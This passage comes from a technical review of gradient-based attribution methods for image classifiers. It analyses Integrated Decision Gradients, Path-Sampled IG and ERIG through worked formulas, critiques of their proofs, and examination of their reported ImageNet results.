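which generally differs from F(x) − F(x′). For 3a + 4b, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1), the directional derivative is 10 everywhere. The attributions are therefore 60 and 40, ten times those of IG. The ratio between the pixels is correct, so the displayed map is the same as IG's, but the total has no useful relation to the output. An output that rises by 1 evenly along the path gives a total of 1, while one that makes the same rise in the first tenth gives 10.

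The appendix of the Integrated Decision Gradients paper claims completeness by changing the variable of integration from α to the output itself. The resulting formula resembles the one for IG, and the appendix concludes that the method is a path method. But a path method multiplies each gradient by the speed at which the pixel changes. After the change of variable, that speed is no longer constant, and the new formula omits it. The formula is still helpful for interpretation, because it shows that Integrated Decision Gradients gives equal weight to equal rises in output, whereas IG gives equal weight to equal distances along the path.

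Integrated Decision Gradients can also give a positive attribution to a pixel that lowers the output. Suppose pixel a raises the output by 1 over the first half of the path and pixel b lowers it by 0.5 over the second half. IG attributes 1 to a and −0.5 to b. Integrated Decision Gradients attributes 2 and +0.5, because it multiplies b's negative derivative by a negative weight. The paper's proofs exclude this case because they assume that the output never falls.

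The method also needs many gradients from a short part of the path. To find that part, it computes the output at 50 evenly spaced points, then distributes 50 gradient evaluations among the segments in proportion to the rise in output. In one example, 31 of the 50 evaluations fall in the first fifth of the path. According to the paper, the resulting map is as strong as one made with 600 evenly spaced steps.

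On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the method beat IG, Split IG, Guided IG and Adversarial Gradient Integration on all four metrics (insertion, deletion, AIC and SIC) for each of three networks. Its insertion score on ResNet101 was 0.592, compared with 0.498 for IG and 0.535 for Split IG. Another test on ResNet101 separates the effect of the weight from that of the sampling.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
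|---|---|---|
| IG, even steps | 0.513 | 0.167 |
| IG, adaptive steps | 0.532 | 0.146 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients, even steps | 0.546 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients, adaptive steps | 0.586 | 0.110 |

The weight alone accounts for less than half of the total gain in insertion score and slightly more than half of the gain in deletion score. The main comparison used adaptive sampling only with the new method, so it overstates the benefit of the weight.

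Adaptive sampling also weights the gradients. As the algorithm is written, a segment gets a gradient evaluation only if it accounts for at least about 1 per cent of the total rise. If 35 of the 50 segments share the last 10 per cent of the rise evenly, each accounts for about 0.3 per cent and gets none. IG with adaptive steps therefore skips most of the flat stretch, much as Split IG does. This could explain why adaptive steps improve the scores even though the formula for IG stays the same.

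#### Path-Sampled IG

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) averages IG over many baselines drawn at random from the straight line between the original baseline and the photograph. A gradient at position α counts only when the random baseline lies before α, so its weight in the average is the probability of that happening, G(α), which is the cumulative distribution function of the random baselines' positions. If those positions are uniformly distributed, G(α) = α.

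This result makes random sampling unnecessary. Software can instead multiply each gradient in an ordinary IG sum by G(α), which takes the same number of gradient evaluations as IG. The attributions add up to the output for the photograph minus the average output at the starting points. If the output rises evenly from 0 to 0.9 over the first 28 per cent of the path and then evenly to 1, that average is 0.81, so the attributions add up to only 0.19.

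The claim about noise rests on a theorem. Kamalov and colleagues model each derivative along the path as a signal plus random noise. The noise has the same variance everywhere, and its values at different points are uncorrelated. The variance of the attribution is then

Var(Path-Sampled IG) = Var(IG) × ∫₀¹ G(α)² dα

For G(α) = α, the integral is 1/3. The calculation is correct, but the weight also shrinks the signal. If the signal is constant along the path, the attribution falls to ∫₀¹ α dα = 1/2 of its IG value, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 1/√3, or 0.58, of its IG value. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls to 0.5/0.58 = 0.87 of its IG value.

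Multiplying an IG map by one half would reduce the variance to a quarter, which is better than a third, without lowering the signal-to-noise ratio. No other distribution of starting points solves the problem for a constant signal, because the square of the average weight cannot exceed the average of the squared weights.

The paper's experiments include this case, since one of the three test functions, x₁ + x₂ + x₃, has a constant gradient. Adding random noise to its gradient gave an attribution variance of 0.00992 for IG and 0.00333 for Path-Sampled IG. If each input moves from 0 to 1, the attribution without noise is 1 for IG and 0.5 for Path-Sampled IG, so the signal-to-noise ratio drops from 10.0 to 8.7. The other two functions, one quadratic and one sigmoidal, gave almost the same variances because the added noise did not depend on the function. Kamalov and colleagues report the variances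 but not the size of the signal, and they do not test an image classifier.

Real noise may not be equally strong along the whole path, which is the best argument for this weighting. Kamalov and colleagues point out that their weight mainly dampens gradients near the baseline. If those gradients are unreliable because the images there are so dark, suppressing them could help. With a constant signal, the method improves the signal-to-noise ratio when the noise variance in the first half of the path is more than twice that in the second half. The method also improves the ratio if the signal grows along the path, by 15 per cent for a signal proportional to α.

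The available measurements suggest the opposite. In the three networks that Miglani and colleagues studied, the climb took up only the first 28 to 49 per cent of the path on average, and the flat part after it gave less stable maps and worse rankings. With uniform starting points, Path-Sampled IG gives the climb only 8 to 24 per cent of the total weight. Since G never decreases, no choice of starting points can give the climb more weight per step than the flat part.

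The assumption of uncorrelated noise is also doubtful, because gradients along the path tend to correlate. In the extreme case where the error and the signal are both constant along the path, the method halves both and changes only the scale of the map.

### ERIG: weighting pixels at each point

Myana and colleagues describe IG, IDGI and their own method in a common form, in which weights wᵢ divide each change in output dⱼ among the pixels:

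Aᵢ(x) ≈ Σⱼ wᵢ(gⱼ) × dⱼ

Here gⱼ is the gradient at step j, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. In IDGI, the weights are proportional to the squared derivatives. Myana and colleagues describe IG as approximately the case where the weights are proportional to the derivatives.

IG fits the common form only if every pixel changes by the same amount. For the function 3a + 4b and a step that raises a by 2 and b by 1, weights proportional to the gradients 3 and 4 would divide the output change of 10 into 4.3 and 5.7. IG gives 6 and 4 because a changes twice as much as b. IG can also give a pixel a negative share, which the common form does not allow. Like IDGI, ERIG ignores how much each pixel changes.

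#### Deriving the weights from entropy

ERIG chooses the most even weights that still favour sensitive pixels. It measures evenness by entropy, −Σᵢ wᵢ ln wᵢ, which is largest when all weights are equal. The weights must satisfy two conditions:

Σᵢ wᵢ = 1 and Σᵢ wᵢgᵢ² ≥ γ

The second condition requires the weighted average of the squared derivatives to reach a threshold γ. When equal weights do not reach it, the method of Lagrange multipliers gives, for every pixel,

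ln wᵢ = constant + λgᵢ²

where λ is the multiplier for the second condition. Taking exponentials and dividing by their sum gives a softmax of the squared derivatives:

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σₖ exp(gₖ²/τ), with τ = 1/λ

In practice, Myana and colleagues set the temperature τ directly instead of choosing γ. A high temperature makes the weights more equal, and a low one concentrates them on the largest derivatives. For 3a + 4b, ERIG gives 0.9 to a and 9.1 to b at τ = 3, and 4.8 and 5.2 at τ = 100. IDGI's 3.6 and 6.4 lie between these, so ERIG can split the attribution more or less evenly than IDGI, depending on τ.

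The derivation shows which weights follow from the two conditions, but not why the output should be divided as evenly as possible among the pixels. With these weights, a pixel the network ignores still receives attribution, because exp(0) is 1. If F = a and b is an unused second pixel, ERIG at τ = 3 gives 58 per cent of the output to a and 42 per cent to b. This violates the sensitivity (b) axiom, which IG and IDGI both satisfy.

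The effect of the temperature τ also depends on the scale of the output. Multiplying the output by 10 multiplies every squared derivative by 100, which has the same effect on ERIG's weights as dividing τ by 100. IG and IDGI maps would only become ten times larger. A temperature that suits probabilities may therefore be wrong for raw class scores.

#### The stability theorem

The theorem concerns what happens when a small change η is added to the photograph. It makes two assumptions about the network. The output changes by at most L_f per unit of distance in the input, and the gradient changes by at most L_g per unit. For a straight path of length ℓ, which here means distance and not the noise measure of Guided IG, the change in the map satisfies

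‖Δ ERIG‖ ≤ (L_f + ½L_gℓ) ‖η‖ × (1 + R(τ))

R(τ) = L_f²L_gℓ / (2τ(L_f + ½L_gℓ))

leaving out terms that vanish faster than η. The factor before 1 + R(τ) limits the part of the change that comes from the network's output along the path. R(τ) limits the additional part that comes from shifts in the weights, relative to the first limit. Doubling τ halves R(τ).

The theorem does not address whether the map is correct, and its limit is lowest when τ is infinite and every pixel receives the same attribution. It also understates the effect of the temperature. The limit on the output part does not contain τ because the proof uses only the fact that ‖w‖, the combined size of the weights, is at most 1. When all 150,528 weights are equal, ‖w‖ is 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026. A high temperature can therefore shrink the map's response to real changes in the output as well as its response to irregular gradients.

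ResNet101 and MobileNetV4 do not meet the second assumption, because their gradients jump at ReLU kinks. Myana and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to F_σ, the smoothed function that SmoothGrad explains. As σ shrinks, the upper bounds on L_g and on the change in the map both grow without limit.

#### Results

ERIG takes about 5 per cent longer per step than IDGI and 25 per cent longer than IG. Myana and colleagues used τ = 3 for their main comparison of six methods on six ImageNet networks. They report that ERIG beat the strongest competitor by an average of 0.44 per cent on insertion, AIC and deletion, and about 28 per cent on localization, and that it was about 55 times more stable than the next-best method.

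These averages depend heavily on a few results. ERIG's lead on the first group of scores depends on the insertion score on MobileNetV4, which is 0.412 for ERIG and 0.356 for the next-best method. Without that score, ERIG is behind by about 0.4 per cent on average. For localization, ERIG's average IoU on DeiT3 is 0.118, compared with 0.047 for the next-best method. Leaving out DeiT3 halves ERIG's average localization lead to about 14 per cent. ERIG still has the best average IoU on all six networks.

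The figure of 55 combines three stability scores, two of which improve when attributions become smaller. On relative input stability, which corrects for attribution size, the average advantage over the next-best method is about 7-fold, ranging from 1.4-fold on ViT-Base to 12.7-fold on DeiT3.

On photographs of cats and dogs, ERIG trailed the strongest competitor by 0.40 per cent on the first group of scores and led by 20 per cent on localization. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds, it led by 3.4 per cent on completeness and 2.1 per cent on contrastivity.

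Myana and colleagues chose τ = 3 after testing values from 0.001 to 1,000 on three networks. Faithfulness and localization peaked around 3, and stability improved sharply there before levelling off.

They also tried varying the temperature along the path, from 10¹⁰ at the baseline to 10⁻¹⁰ at the photograph. This gives all pixels equal weights near the baseline, on the premise that gradients there are less informative. The deletion score worsened by 0.20 to 0.35 on every network. The best reply for Path-Sampled IG rests on the same premise, so the result counts somewhat against that reply. But near the photograph, the schedule also concentrates the weights on very few pixels, which could be the main cause of the worse scores.

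#### Are the weights almost equal?

Suppose the squared derivatives are all much smaller than τ. Since exp(z) is close to 1 + z for small z, the weights become

wᵢ ≈ (1/N) × (1 + (gᵢ² − m)/τ)

where N is the number of inputs and m is the mean squared derivative. Adding up the changes in output gives

Aᵢ ≈ (F(x) − F(x′))/N + (1/(Nτ)) × ∫ (gᵢ² − m) dF

The first term is a uniform map. Only the second distinguishes between pixels, and it may be tiny in comparison.

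Myana and colleagues do not report the size of the derivatives, but their other results provide a way to check it. The most direct evidence is their experiment that changed only the signs of ERIG's weights. Changing signs should increase the speckle only moderately in an ordinary map, where a few pixels have large values and most are near zero, but it turns an almost uniform map into a scatter of equal positive and negative values. According to the published LINV-C scores, the standard deviation of the speckle rose by a factor of about 800 on ResNet101 and more than 2,000 on the other five networks.

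If the weights are almost equal, the signed version gives a pixel with a tiny derivative nearly the same weight as one with a large derivative. Its lower insertion scores may then come from discarding the size of the derivatives, which would weaken the experiment's evidence for ignoring signs.

The overall size of the maps gives a second check. A map whose attributions add up to a change in output Δ has a size ‖A‖ of at least Δ/√N, and only a uniform map reaches this minimum. Comparing relative input stability with the local Lipschitz constant gives an estimate of ‖A‖. The local Lipschitz constant, which Myana and colleagues also report, divides the change in the map by the change in the image without correcting for the size of either. If a typical input value after preprocessing has a magnitude of about 1, the maps have the following sizes.

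| Network | Change in output for which a uniform map would have ERIG's size | ERIG insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| EfficientNet | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| ViT-Base | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| EVA-02 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| DeiT3 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The insertion score is an average confidence, so the confidence in the full photograph is probably at least as high. The two columns are close, which means ERIG's maps are about as small as their totals allow. The estimate is rough because it divides averages over many photographs, and it falls below the insertion score for EVA-02 and DeiT3. But by the same method, an IG map on ResNet101 is almost 300 times larger than ERIG's, a difference far too large for the roughness of the estimate to explain.

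Two other results suggest that the weights are far from equal. Myana and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the weights were at each step for 100 photographs. ERIG's weights were the closest to equal where the output was flat, but about as concentrated as IDGI's where it changed rapidly. This is hard to reconcile with the speckle and size estimates, unless the measurement rescaled the weights or a minority of photographs with large derivatives dominated the average.

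ERIG also scored between 0.948 and 0.985 for contrastivity on FunnyBirds. A uniform map would score about 0.5, because its attribution cannot move from one part of the bird to another, so the weights must differ substantially in these tests. This may be because the tests explain raw class scores, which usually have larger derivatives than probabilities.

The complexity measures in the appendix cannot settle this question. ERIG's ImageNet maps look highly concentrated when measured by entropy and JPEG compressibility, but both measures are calculated on greyscale images with 256 levels. Converting a map to such an image can stretch small differences across the full range, so the result does not show how large those differences were in the original attributions.

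If the ImageNet weights are almost equal, the stability scores mostly measure the uniform part of the map. Suppose two pixels have attributions of 1,000.3 and 999.7, and a slight change to the photograph swaps these values. The map appears extremely stable because it has changed by less than 0.1 per cent, but the pixels' ranking has reversed. A display that stretches the values from black to white would turn the white pixel black and the black pixel white. The noise scores have the same weakness, because LINV uses the absolute size of the variation. Once the weights are nearly equal, raising τ tenfold divides the variation by ten and adds 2 to LINV without changing which pixels rank highest.

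Subtracting each map's mean before computing relative input stability would remove the uniform part and show whether the remaining pattern is stable. Insertion, deletion and AIC do not need this correction because they depend only on the order of the pixels. In the nearly uniform case, ERIG ranks pixels by their squared derivatives, weighted by the change in output. IDGI does almost the same, but divides by the sum of the squared derivatives at each step. That would explain why the two methods score so similarly on most networks.

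The exponential can make weights change abruptly even when most of them are almost equal. At τ = 3 and with 150,528 inputs, a derivative of 1 raises an input's weight to only 1.4 times the average, but a derivative of 6 gives it more than half of the total if the other derivatives are small. Such jumps could explain some exceptions to ERIG's stability. On the cat and dog photographs, ERIG had the worst relative input stability of six methods on ViT-B. On ResNet101, replacing the black baseline with a random colour for each image worsened the same score from 1.1 to 90.
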